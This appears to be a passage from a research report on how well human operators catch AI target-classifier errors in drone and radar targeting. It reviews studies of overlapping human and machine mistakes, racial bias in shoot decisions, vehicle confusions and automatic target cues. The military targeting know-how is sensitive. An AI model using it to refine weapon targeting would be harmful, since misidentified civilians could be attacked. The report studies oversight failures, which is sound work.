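A few pictures can change any of these numbers considerably. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of equally accurate judges with a true kappa of 0.5. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap earlier researchers had reported between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per judge, with accuracy near 75% and never above 90%.

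They also found that estimates of kappa are too low on average when judges make very few errors and the test is small, because some samples then contain no errors by one of the judges, and kappa for those samples is 0. A short trial of a good classifier with good operators will therefore tend to understate how much their mistakes overlap.

A laboratory can choose pictures that people get wrong a quarter of the time. Someone testing a weapon has to find out what happens on the objects the weapon will meet, where errors may be much rarer. In the example, 1,000 civilian objects yield only 58 false nominations, and the catch rate rests on those 58. The usual approximation for the margin of error is

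1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 58) = 0.12

so the catch rate is 64% plus or minus about 12 points. It could plausibly be 52% or 76%, which would mean 28 surviving errors or 14. The standard formula for kappa gives a range of roughly 0.12 to 0.31.

Narrowing the margin to 5 points requires about 350 false nominations, and getting that many requires testing the classifier on about 6,100 civilian objects whose true identity the testers know. If the classifier falsely nominated only 1% of civilian objects, the same precision would require about 35,000 such objects. Testers who want separate figures for hidden people, civilians with tools and lookalike vehicles need enough false nominations in each category.

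If ten operators judge the same 58 false nominations, they produce 580 decisions, but about only 58 objects. The extra decisions add little if nearly everybody misidentifies some of those objects and nobody misidentifies the others. Testers can also collect false nominations faster by filling the test with hard objects, but they then have to weight the results to match the mix of objects in the field, which requires knowing that mix.

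### Networks fail more like one another than like people

The early experiments compared people with convolutional networks, a type of classifier that builds its answer from small patches of an image. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used the answers of ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures were line drawings and some were silhouettes. A third set of 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and the shape counted as the right answer.

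On that third set, kappa was 0.331 between one person and another, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. The networks resembled each other far more, with kappa as high as 0.793 for two networks of quite different design. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies to recognise objects.

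The low kappas are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look, though it may well be right. People correctly identified between 62% and 86% of the shapes in the third set, while ResNet-50 identified only 18%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.12 on average, so 0.068 is more than half the possible maximum. The accuracies were closer for silhouettes, at 75% for people and 54% for the networks. On those images, the networks that did better on ordinary photographs also made more human-like errors.

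*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) describes a later, much larger experiment. In it, 90 people gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered photographs, including blurred, noisy, rotated and low-contrast ones, and 52 models classified the same pictures. Kappa between people and models, averaged over the 17 sets, ranged from 0.138 to 0.281.

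Klein and colleagues reanalysed these answers with confidence intervals and confirmed the main result, that people agreed with each other about which pictures were hard more than any model agreed with them. Part of that difference is expected, because two people usually have closer accuracies than a person and a model do. The ranking of the models mostly did not hold up, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The difference between a score of 0.20 and one of 0.22 in the original table therefore means very little.

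This is moderately good news for using people to confirm a classifier's nominations. Suppose a classifier and its checker each err on 10% of civilian objects. A human checker whose errors have a kappa of 0.2 with the classifier's catches 72% of its false nominations. A second network with a kappa of 0.7, which is common between networks trained on the same photographs, catches 27%. The person is a much better check than another similar classifier, but still catches well short of the 90% expected if their errors were independent of the classifier's.

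### Which pictures cause the shared errors

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) traced the close agreement between networks of very different design mostly to very easy and very hard pictures. They tested eleven such models on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a public collection that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. Nearly all of the models classified the same 46.0% of the photographs correctly and another 11.5% incorrectly. When the researchers removed both groups, kappa fell sharply, and for many pairs of models it approached zero. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict much the same for programs given inputs of unequal difficulty.

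Meding and colleagues then asked people with no experience of machine learning to look at pairs of photographs, one from each extreme, and pick the one that networks would find easier. They chose correctly 81.4% of the time. In a follow-up, eight people described what was in a sample of the photographs. The models' average accuracy was 61% on photographs whose presentation these people found normal and 34% on those whose presentation they found very odd. Photographs that contained several kinds of object, with no obvious main one, were also hard for the models.

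The 81.4% figure does not show that people and classifiers make the same mistakes, because a person can see that a photograph is odd and still recognise what is in it. Noticing the oddness might even help an operator, who could learn to distrust a label on a strangely angled truck. But the participants compared two extremes side by side, whereas an operator sees one nomination at a time and has to decide whether it is odd enough to doubt.

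Xu and colleagues examined mistakes directly, testing 31 models on 14 of the 17 sets of pictures from the 2021 experiment. They regrouped the pictures into four levels by how much each alteration lowered human accuracy, from ordinary pictures to ones on which people could only guess. This let them compare, for example, a slight blur with a strong loss of contrast if people found the two equally hard.

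People tended to misidentify the same moderately altered pictures, and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that some pictures contain a "false lead", a feature that points towards one particular wrong category. Some of the same features also led models to the wrong category. On moderately hard pictures that both a person and a model got wrong, several models gave the person's wrong label almost as often as another person would have. A bundle of pipes propped up on a flatbed could be a false lead for both the classifier and the operator.

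On severely altered pictures, agreement between people fell, and agreement about the wrong label fell faster. Convolutional networks' errors were relatively close to people's on moderately altered pictures, but had almost nothing in common with them on heavily blurred or noisy ones. So a kappa measured on a clear day isn't a safe estimate of the kappa in fog, and may be too high or too low.

At the most extreme level, people did no better than chance and agreed on hardly anything. A low kappa is again misleading here, because kappa only measures agreement beyond what chance predicts. Two judges guessing independently among 16 categories would have a kappa of 0, but they would both be wrong 88% of the time.

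### What more time does

In all the experiments on altered photographs, people saw each picture for about a fifth of a second. Researchers keep the time short for a fair comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. An operator usually has longer, and there is good evidence that the extra time matters.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 51 everyday objects upright and at odd angles. For nearly half of the rotated pictures, they chose angles at which a strong network called Noisy Student had misidentified the object. Twenty-four people then chose between two labels for each picture, one of which was correct. For the pictures the network had misidentified, the other label was the network's wrong answer. The researchers did not tell participants where the labels came from.

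With unlimited time, people took two seconds on average and identified 98.9% of the rotated objects. Even if all their mistakes had been on pictures that Noisy Student misclassified, they would have been right on at least 97% of those pictures. When the picture appeared for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to 69.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The five image-only networks in the comparison did no better than the hurried people, and the best network identified 70.1% of the rotated objects. Limiting people to 40 or 150 milliseconds lowered their accuracy to the level of a network's, but they still made different mistakes from the networks. If that carried over to targeting, an operator under pressure would be a poor check on the classifier mainly because they would make more mistakes in general.

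The near-perfect result for unhurried people should also be discounted somewhat, because the objects were shown whole and alone against an empty background, and one of the two labels was always right. An operator confirming a launcher may have no correct label to choose from, and two extra seconds cannot add detail that the sensor never recorded. The experiment shows that people can identify an object from an unfamiliar view when all the information is in the picture.

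Choosing pictures that fool one network also biases the comparison against networks in general. Ollikka and colleagues therefore reported separate results for the rotated pictures that Noisy Student had recognised. People were nearly perfect on those too, while the best of the other image-only networks reached 82% accuracy.

### Whether newer models err more like people

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both images and text, was an exception. It identified 97.7% of the rotated objects, almost as many as people did with unlimited time. It made too few mistakes on this test to show whether its errors are human-like, so researchers need harder pictures to find out.

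At a given accuracy, a classifier whose errors resemble a person's is less useful to an operator, because the operator catches fewer of them. Xu and colleagues see human-like errors as a reason for trust, since people find such failures easier to predict and understand. That may be true for someone who uses a classifier alone, but in a system that relies on a person to reject the classifier's mistakes, a classifier is safer if its mistakes look obviously wrong to people.

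The evidence that models are moving towards human-like errors is strongest for those trained on pictures together with text. In the 2021 experiment, CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, had the highest kappa, 0.281. Xu and colleagues also found that such models were the most consistently human-like on both moderately and severely altered pictures. Among models trained on images alone, convolutional networks were closer to people on moderately altered pictures, while vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, were closer on severely altered ones. No model came near to agreeing with people as much as two people agree with each other. Xu and colleagues could not separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training, so captions may not be the reason the models trained with text are more human-like.

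Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model fails on the same pictures as people. Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate models made more human-like errors on five of their 17 image sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with mismatched shape and texture. On the other 12, where the models were more accurate than people, greater accuracy brought no such change. Noisy Student was the most accurate model, at 83% compared with CLIP's 71%, but its kappa with people was only 0.169. That kappa may be low partly because Noisy Student was much more accurate than the human participants.

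A method that doesn't depend on errors also gives evidence against convergence. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they worked out from the neurons' activity how strongly each picture leaned towards one or the other. They did the same with the internal activity of 43 networks, then correlated the two sets of leanings.

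The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, and the networks averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less it resembled the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. Training on larger collections of images did not reverse this. Qian and colleagues avoid the problem of having too few errors to compare, which is an advantage over kappa. But they decoded brain activity in two animals that were only looking at the pictures, which is very different from an operator making a decision.

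So better classifiers do not always fail more like people, but among models that learn from captioned images, there is reason to suspect that they do. A rough calculation suggests how much of the gain in accuracy this could cancel. If an operator and a classifier each misidentify 10% of civilian objects, with a kappa of 0.17 between them, about 25 of every 1,000 civilian objects become surviving errors, and the catch rate is 75%. If a new classifier makes half as many false nominations but has a kappa of 0.28 with the same operator, the catch rate drops to 51%. About 25 errors still survive, so nearly all of the improvement is lost.

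The two kappas come from tests of Noisy Student and CLIP on altered photographs, so the exact break-even point does not apply to any real weapon. The calculation does show that an army could buy a classifier that makes half as many false nominations and still wrongly attack the same number of civilians.

### How far the photographs carry over

The evidence on overlap comes from fewer people than a reader might expect from the number of studies. Klein and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both reanalysed answers from the 2021 experiment, and Xu and colleagues had only four participants for each alteration. If those participants were unusual in some way, all three sets of results would have the same flaw.

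A larger problem is that the pictures differ from drone footage. Most began as photographs that someone had framed so that the object was reasonably large and in view, which a drone camera doesn't do. Some of the alterations resemble field conditions, since blur can look like distance and low contrast like haze. Others, such as false colours or scrambled frequency patterns, have no obvious battlefield counterpart. None of the experiments used thermal images or a military classifier.

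These studies also treat all misidentifications alike, so mistaking a chair for a dog counts the same as mistaking a dog for a chair. In targeting, the direction of the error matters, because a person and a classifier who both overlook the same tanks would have a higher kappa without any more errors surviving confirmation. The relevant measure is their overlap in mistaking civilian objects for targets, which could be higher or lower than the overall figure. The correct answers in these experiments also depend only on appearance, so nobody had to judge whether a correctly identified pickup was a lawful target.

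Finally, the participants, many of them students, had no special knowledge of what they were looking at. A gunner who has spent months learning to identify vehicles may see at once that the flatbed has no launch rails, but months of looking for launchers may also make a bundle of pipes look more like a launcher.

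## Hidden people, civilians with tools and lookalike vehicles

Researchers have studied hidden people, civilians with tools and lookalike vehicles separately, and have seldom tested people and classifiers on the same images. One usually has to infer the overlap in their errors by comparing mistakes that different researchers collected with different images.

### A man behind a wall

Seen from directly overhead, a standing adult is about half a metre wide and 30 centimetres deep. If each pixel of a drone's image covers a 10-centimetre square of ground, the adult takes up about 15 pixels, and a branch hiding half of the adult leaves seven or eight. A lower angle gives more pixels, but a wall or car door then tends to hide the legs and hands. In both cases, the image is missing much of the outline, which helps to show that this is a person, and often the hands, which help to show what the person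 is doing.

A classifier may overlook a partly hidden man, which is a missed target if he is a fighter and does him no harm if he is a civilian. It may also assign a label that the visible pixels don't support. For example, it may mistake the top edge of a gate for a rifle, or a heap of debris for a body, as the detector in *SAFARI* did with the rubble of a collapsed building. Only the second kind of mistake reaches the operator as a false nomination.

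*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) describes partly hidden objects as still difficult for deep networks, even though the networks match or beat people on some benchmarks. Its opening photographs show a cat behind a suitcase, a cat behind a boot and a cat behind another cat. The last arrangement is probably the worst for targeting, because the object in front belongs to the same category as the one it hides. If an armed man stands in front of an unarmed one, a classifier or a hurried operator could attribute the rifle to the wrong man.

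*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) compared how well people and several models recognised objects that were almost hidden. Models that could compete with people on unobstructed objects did not necessarily hold up as well under heavy covering. Nor did coping with a uniform patch over part of the picture guarantee that a model could cope with real obstacles. A likely reason is that a grey patch only removes information, whereas a fence adds straight edges, and a straight edge beside a man's shoulder can look like a gun barrel. Testing a classifier by blanking out parts of pictures therefore shows little about how it will perform in an orchard.

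This implies that people can recognise some covered objects that the machine gets wrong, so a person confirming targets could catch those errors. But the same work tested a model that recognises an object by combining votes from its visible parts. This model did better than the others on covered objects, and its results correlated more closely with human ones. If that correlation extends to individual pictures, the model has the same trade-off as CLIP with its human-like errors. It makes fewer mistakes, but a person would repeat a larger share of those that remain.

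Part of the human advantage seems to come from recognizing how an object's parts are arranged. Covering an object changes its surroundings, but the parts still in view keep their arrangement, such as a shoulder below a head. Operators can also use context that no single frame contains. An operator who watched the man walk to the wall with a watering can has a reason to doubt that the dark edge is a rifle, and one who waits ten seconds may see him step out. Someone who receives only a cropped still and a label lacks this context.

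An operator probably catches a smaller share of the classifier's errors when more of the person is hidden. Suppose a camera records 300 unarmed men, of whom 100 are nearly in full view, 100 are half hidden and 100 are almost completely hidden. The classifier wrongly labels 5, 40 and 50 of them as armed. The operator, judging alone, would make that mistake on 3%, 10% and 50% of the three groups. If the operator reviews the 95 mislabelled men and errs at the same rates, about 29 are still labelled as armed, and 25 of those are almost completely hidden.

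These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the 2019 result and with the fact that no observer can recover detail the sensor didn't record. The operator helps most in the middle group, rejecting nine in ten false nominations. In the last group, neither the operator nor the classifier can identify the object reliably, and the operator is most useful when they decline to guess. If an army forbade operators to confirm targets that show less than a minimum amount of detail, it would remove most of the remaining errors in this example, but it would also let some hidden fighters go.

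Neither of these works tested judgments of whether a half-hidden person was armed, and neither used drone footage. Applying findings about a covered cat to a covered man who may have a rifle is an inference, and aerial images could make the operator's task easier or harder.

### A hoe, a phone or a gun

A long-handled hoe differs from a rifle mainly in having a blade at one end and no stock at the other. From far enough away, a thermal camera may record only the line between the ends. The operator or classifier then has to identify the object from something other than its shape.

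Police shootings have led psychologists to study what people do in that position. In 2001 Keith Payne showed participants a face just before a picture of a gun or a hand tool. After a black face, they recognised guns more quickly and were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun than after a white one. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues had participants decide whether to shoot.

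In their video game, a man appeared without warning in a photograph of a place such as a park, a railway station or a city pavement. He held either a gun (a revolver or a pistol) or a drinks can, camera, phone or wallet. Participants pressed one button to shoot and another to hold fire, 80 times in total. They lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one, so the scoring favoured shooting. The first group had 850 milliseconds to answer and the second had 630.

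| Time limit | Unarmed white men shot | Unarmed black men shot | Armed white men not shot | Armed black men not shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 ms | 6.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 630 ms | 12.0% | 16.5% | 12.3% | 7.4% |

Participants shot about twice as many unarmed men when they had less time to respond. Correll and colleagues had also raised the penalty for answering late and tied pay to the score, so the shorter limit may not explain the whole increase. The participants were undergraduates, about 40 in each group.

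In the faster game, participants could tell armed from unarmed men equally well whatever the men's race. On a standard scale of how distinct the two groups appeared to them, the figures were 2.47 for white men and 2.48 for black men. Expectation instead affected what would be called the threshold in a classifier. Participants required less apparent threat before shooting a black man than a white man.

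The most interesting pictures for confirmation are six that Correll and colleagues left out of their main analysis of the faster game. More than 90% of participants shot one unarmed man. Over a third responded wrongly to four other unarmed men and one armed man. Each picture contained a potentially misleading detail, such as a stripe on a man's shorts that could pass for a gun because of where his arm was.

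Correll and colleagues were measuring racial bias, so it made sense to check whether a few odd pictures were driving the result. Someone estimating how many classifier errors survive human review would want to keep those pictures. The five unarmed men in them were an eighth of all the unarmed men in the game but accounted for at least 30% of the mistaken shots, by a rough calculation from the published rates. People like these participants would reject about 86% of a classifier's false nominations if it chose at random from the other 35 types of picture of unarmed men, but fewer than one in ten if it chose the man with the 90% error rate.

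Later work mostly supports the finding that race affects the decision to shoot. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 such studies and found that participants were quicker to shoot armed black targets, slower to hold fire on unarmed ones and more ready to shoot black targets in general. Columbia University's *Racial Stereotypes Can Make Us See Weapons Where They Don't Exist* reports bias in identifying weapons among 31 people in a brain scanner and another 422 online, including participants of every racial background. Results for trained people are more mixed. In some experiments, police officers showed the bias in how quickly they answered but not in how often they were wrong.

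An operator's expectations may depend more on the place, the briefing or the job itself than on race. Intagliata's *Gun-Toting Increases Bias to See Guns Toted* describes an experiment in which volunteers held either a toy gun or a foam ball while they identified what other people were carrying. Those holding the gun were more likely to see guns. It is unknown whether operating an armed drone has the same effect.

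Extra time can undo some of these mistakes. In Payne's later experiments, described in Ohio State University's *Whites More Likely to Misidentify Tools as Guns*, participants who had enough time corrected their errors, which suggests that they could see the tool clearly but had failed to control their first response. Extra time will help more with a wallet seen in good light than with a warm line on a thermal screen.

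None of these experiments ran a weapon detector on the same pictures. A detector trained on photographs of armed men could plausibly respond to any dark, hand-sized object, such as the black phone and black wallet in the shooting game. An inexpensive overlap study could show whether the detector would pick out the man with the striped shorts.

There is at least a good reason to expect some overlap, because expectation in a person and co-occurrence in training data can produce the same mistake by the same arithmetic. An observer who combines the setting with the shape should multiply two ratios:

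odds of a rifle = (odds of a rifle in this setting) × (how much likelier this shape is from a rifle than from a hoe)

Suppose a hoe is three times as likely as a rifle to produce the thin line over the farmer's shoulder, so the second ratio is 1/3. On a front line where nine in ten men carrying something long have a rifle, the first ratio is 9, and the odds of a rifle are 3 to 1, a 75% chance. In a farming district where one in ten has a rifle, the first ratio is 1/9, and the same picture gives odds of 1 to 27, a chance of about 4%. An operator trained on the front line who moves to the district will see too many rifles until their expectations change.

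Even without a briefing, a classifier can learn the first ratio from its training pictures. If most of the men photographed beside trenches carried rifles, a trench raises the score. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from radar images of vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every picture of a well-known set of ten military types and trained a network on the strip of ground that remained. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In a newer set of 40 civilian models, the figure was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing.

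This shows that the ground could be used to identify the vehicle, though an ordinary network might not have used it. Shaya therefore trained networks on vehicles in two simple landscapes and tested them in factories, towns and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. A network trained only on the vehicles, with the ground blanked out, reached 30.8%, so training with the background had reduced accuracy in new places.

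If an army trains its classifier on pictures from one front and trains its operators there too, both may apply the same wrong odds in the farming district. They would then share a source of error even though neither uses the other's output. This is an inference, because Shaya tested no operators and Correll and colleagues tested no detectors. An operator who grew up on a farm might catch nearly all of these mistakes.

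### Vehicles that look alike

When people confuse two vehicles, they usually cannot see a part that distinguishes them. O'Kane (1997), in *An Account of Object Identification Confusions*, asked trained military observers to identify vehicles in thermal images at various distances, angles and levels of noise. O'Kane also built a branching tree of how similar the vehicles were, based on the distinguishing parts an observer could detect and not on the observers' mistakes. The distance between two vehicles in the tree strongly predicted how often observers confused them. In an experiment with line drawings of tanks, *Object Identification Errors Can be Predicted from Attention Biases Acquired During Training* predicted up to half of the confusions from how trainees sorted the pictures into groups.

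Which parts of an object are detectable depends on distance and angle. *CVIPLUS* (Dyer and O'Kane, 1997), a study of a thermal training program for American soldiers, found that early in one experiment, 67 infantry soldiers identified 83% of vehicles from the side but only 60% from the front or rear. From the front and rear, they confused the Soviet-designed T-72 tank with the American M1, and the Soviet-designed BMP infantry carrier with both the T-72 and the American M2. They could easily tell the American vehicles apart but had trouble with the foreign ones, which were all low and relatively cool and looked alike from the front and from the rear. Some of these confusions persisted after extensive training.

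Classifiers have their own set of vehicles that they confuse. In *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024), a network for radar images was right 97.75% of the time. It did worst on the ZSU-23-4, a tracked anti-aircraft gun, mistaking 5.32% of those images for the BTR-70, a wheeled carrier. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained classifiers entirely on simulated radar images, because armies can rarely image every enemy vehicle from every angle. These classifiers identified almost 88% of real images correctly. The classifiers in *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model* (2025), trained on only ten images of each type, confused the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72.

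| Pair | Soldiers, thermal images | Classifiers, radar images |
|---|---|---|
| BMP-2 and T-72 | Confused, mainly from the front | Confused when training images were few |
| BMP-2 and BTR | Confused from the front | Confused when training images were few |
| T-72 and M1 | Confused from front and rear | M1 not among the ten radar types |
| BMP-2 and M2 | Confused from the front | M2 not among the ten radar types |
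| ZSU-23-4 and BTR | Not reported as a persistent confusion | Confused in about 5% of ZSU-23-4 images |

Soldiers confused two pairs of vehicles that the classifiers could also have confused, and the classifiers confused both. When Dyer and O'Kane first tested soldiers on eight vehicles together, the soldiers did worst on the ZSU-23-4 gun, at 44%, and the 2024 network also did worst on it. These results are consistent with shared difficulty, but they are weak evidence for it. The soldiers' and classifiers' lists have only a handful of vehicles in common, and the soldiers saw heat from ground level while the classifiers had radar images from the air. Even when a pair is on both lists, the person and the classifier may not have failed on the same picture.

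Operators and classifiers may also make mistakes for different reasons. The 2024 work suggests that its network confused the gun with the BTR-70 because both have a round turret, and the BMP-2 with tanks because both have a gun barrel. That resembles O'Kane's account of human mistakes. But Shaya found that a network could name most of the vehicles in this kind of image from the surrounding ground alone, so the turret may have had little effect on the network's answer. If the background caused the mistake, an operator who can see the vehicle clearly ought to catch it.

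Two of Shaya's other results suggest more overlap between human and classifier errors. The classifier lost accuracy quickly when it saw vehicles from a steeper or shallower angle than in training. It identified 57% of the 40 civilian vehicle models when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. The views used to test people have a similar gap. Melfi and David complain in *Is That T-72 Friendly?* that the US Army's vehicle recognition test uses static front and side views, often of poor quality, rather than the views a drone operator sees. A truck seen from steeply above could easily be hard for both people and classifiers to identify.

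Shaya also gave the classifier training images at the test angle for most vehicles but not for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had images at that angle. The classifier labelled most of them as vehicles it had been trained on at that angle. A classifier might mistake a builder's flatbed for a launcher in the same way if an army's library has thousands of pictures of launchers from above and few of builders' trucks.

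Operators' training can be just as lopsided. In Dyer and O'Kane's experiments, soldiers' scores on thermal images rose by an average of 34 points for the vehicles in their lessons and by only 6 for the others. *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training* (O'Kane and O'Connor, 1998) reports that similar software significantly improved recognition among 109 soldiers at Fort Hood in Texas, but it taught them to recognise military vehicles. Dyer and O'Kane warn that soldiers who can tell A from B, and D from E, will not automatically be able to tell A or B from D or E. Learning to tell six armoured vehicles apart also gives soldiers no practice in rejecting lookalikes such as a load of pipes.

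All the pairs in the table are military vehicles, which limits what the comparison can show about civilian trucks. The mistakes also differ in their consequences. Mistaking an enemy BMP-2 for a T-72 still identifies it as an enemy vehicle, but mistaking an M1 for a T-72 may get an American crew killed. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) comes closer to the civilian problem because its infrared pictures include a pickup truck and a sport utility vehicle alongside tanks and carriers. But the backgrounds are similar and stationary, and successive frames are nearly identical. The study also left out two kinds of equipment that always appeared together, one often hiding the other, which made the experiment cleaner but removed some of the hardest pictures.

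Melfi and David describe a 2025 exercise in Germany in which a Czech unit with T-72s fought alongside American troops against an opposing force that also had T-72s. American forward observers and helicopter crews repeatedly targeted the Czech tanks because they assumed that any vehicle of Soviet design was hostile. Seeing the tanks more clearly would not have prevented this mistake. In another exercise, one American brigade recorded more than 40 misidentifications, including cases in which soldiers reported friendly BTR carriers as enemy ones.

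The AI tools used in these exercises could distinguish only broad categories, such as tracked and wheeled vehicles. A more capable classifier would not have solved the problem by itself, and could have made it worse. If it had labelled a Czech tank "T-72", the type would have been correct, and the label would have seemed to support what the observers already believed. The same problem arises when a civilian drives an ex-army truck. When the operator and the classifier have only appearance to go on, and two vehicles of different status look the same, they make nearly all the same mistakes.

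### The Maven figures

Articles about human and machine target recognition often repeat one comparison from Project Maven, the American programme behind the Maven Smart System. People were right about 84% of the time and the algorithm about 60%. The figures come from a Bloomberg report of 29 February 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints the report's opening, which describes an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a disused tank as a target, soldiers agreed, and the system passed the target to a rocket launcher.

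The comparison is out of date, but it is still a useful example of what two accuracy figures leave out. According to Lawfare, Maven's software was reportedly supporting American forces at war in the first half of 2026, and percentages published in early 2024 can't describe the models in use by then.

If the soldiers and the algorithm had judged the same 1,000 images, which is a generous assumption, the algorithm would have been wrong on 400 and the soldiers on 160. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 64. But the same error rates allow any overlap from 0 to 160 images, so the soldiers could have correctly judged anywhere from 60% to 100% of the images the algorithm got wrong.

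The figures also don't separate false nominations from missed targets. If the test consisted entirely of pictures of tanks, every error was a failure to recognise one, and the result can't be used to estimate how often either would mistake a farm vehicle for a tank. Dyer and O'Kane also point out that scores fall when a test contains many similar vehicles and rise when the vehicles are distinct, so the same soldiers could score 84% on one set of pictures and 60% on another. To learn how well people would catch Maven's errors, somebody would have to publish the four cells, with the civilian objects counted separately.

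### Likely overlap for each kind

Every entry in the second column of this table is an inference. The last column shows how strong the evidence is on whether people and classifiers misidentify the same objects. That evidence can be weak even where the evidence about people or classifiers separately is good.

| Kind of object | Likely overlap in mistakes | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person partly hidden, with some structure visible | Low to moderate, and lower if the operator watched the person beforehand | People and models have attempted the same heavily covered objects, but not armed people seen from a drone | Weak to moderate |
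| Person almost completely hidden | Many joint errors, because neither has enough to go on | Follows from the missing pixels | Weak |
| Civilian with a tool | Moderate, and higher if operator and classifier both learned from the same front | Many experiments on people; for classifiers, only an analogy with radar backgrounds | Weak |
| Lookalike vehicle | Moderate at long range or unfamiliar angles; low where the classifier relied on the background | Separate lists of mistakes with a few pairs in common, all military | Weak |
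| Same type of vehicle, different side or use | Close to total if both judge by appearance | American troops' mistakes in the 2025 exercises, and the fact that the vehicles look alike | Moderate |

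## Experiments with operators using automatic target cues

The overlap estimates so far come from people and classifiers that worked separately. An operator with a box on the screen may do better than those estimates suggest if the box marks an object they would have missed, or worse if it marks the wrong one. Comparing judgements with and without the box can measure both deference and shared difficulty, as long as the aid makes its own mistakes. One Air Force experiment from the 1990s used this design.

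### A missile launcher and a truck that resembled it

After the 1991 Gulf War, there was no evidence that American forces had destroyed a single mobile Iraqi Scud launcher. In 1995 the Air Force therefore flew an F-15 with an improved radar past a real Scud launcher parked in Florida. A Soviet communications van and a German MAN truck were parked beside it. The planners chose the truck because its size, number of axles and engine position resembled the launcher's. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), used the radar images to test whether an algorithm's cues helped people find the launcher.

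The vehicles stood uncovered in an open field, on a road beside a line of trees, or among scattered bushes and pines. Trees also return a strong radar signal, so the pines produced the heaviest clutter. The algorithm detected groups of pixels that stood out from their surroundings. It was meant to then classify them, but its developers lacked the training images for that step. See and colleagues therefore drew boxes around the four regions that stood out most in each image, and a box meant only that something there returned a strong signal.

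Twelve volunteers from an Air Force base, with no operational radar experience, looked at each of 180 images twice, once with boxes and once without. They clicked on the object they took for the launcher, which could be outside the boxes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The table gives the share of correct answers, with mean confidence in brackets.

| Cues | Open field | Beside trees | Among scattered pines |
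|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes, all images | 95% (5.1) | 80% (4.2) | 63% (3.1) |
| Boxes, all images | 94% (5.0) | 83% (4.5) | 62% (3.8) |
| All four boxes on background | 100% (5.1) | 61% (4.0) | 51% (2.5) |
| Boxes on launcher and lookalike truck | 95% (4.9) | 91% (4.9) | 53% (4.3) |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% (5.0) | 96% (4.6) | 82% (4.6) |

The top two rows are the cleanest comparison because they cover the same images. The boxes hardly changed accuracy anywhere. Among the pines, accuracy went from 63% to 62% while confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is bad for confirmation, because often only an operator's doubt prompts a second look.

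These figures do not establish See and colleagues' further conclusion that people did worse with entirely false cues than with no cues at all. The 63% without cues is an average over all the images among the pines, while the 51% with false cues covers only the third of them on which the algorithm missed every vehicle, and those images may have been harder. If the boxes had no effect, people would also have scored 51%, 53% and 82% on the three groups without boxes, for an average of 62%, one point from the measured figure. If the groups were instead equally hard, at 63% each without boxes, then false boxes lowered scores by 12 points and boxes on all three vehicles raised them by 19. The published averages are consistent with either explanation or any mixture of the two.

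The open-field results suggest that the images did differ. People found the launcher every time when all four boxes were on background, but only 86% of the time when the boxes marked every vehicle. Boxes on the other two vehicles may have misled some people, but a difference between the images is at least as likely an explanation.

Bright pines may also explain why the algorithm and the observers failed together among the trees. The algorithm ranked regions by how strongly they stood out, and See and colleagues had told the observers to look for three bright returns close together, so a few pines brighter than the launcher could mislead both. In the open field, the algorithm failed on images that no observer found hard, so its mistakes there were unrelated to human difficulty.

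The twelve observers had also judged the falsely cued images without boxes. Their scores from those judgments would show how much of the drop was due to misdirection, but See and colleagues published only the pooled figures.

The row for the launcher and the lookalike truck is closest to the builder's flatbed problem. Among the pines, people were right 53% of the time, compared with 63% over all the unaided images, but their mean confidence was higher, at 4.3 compared with 3.1. Their correct answers were also faster, averaging 5.7 seconds instead of about 8.5. The mean confidence includes both right and wrong answers, so people may have been less sure when they were wrong. See and colleagues do not report which object people chose by mistake, though the boxed truck is the obvious candidate.

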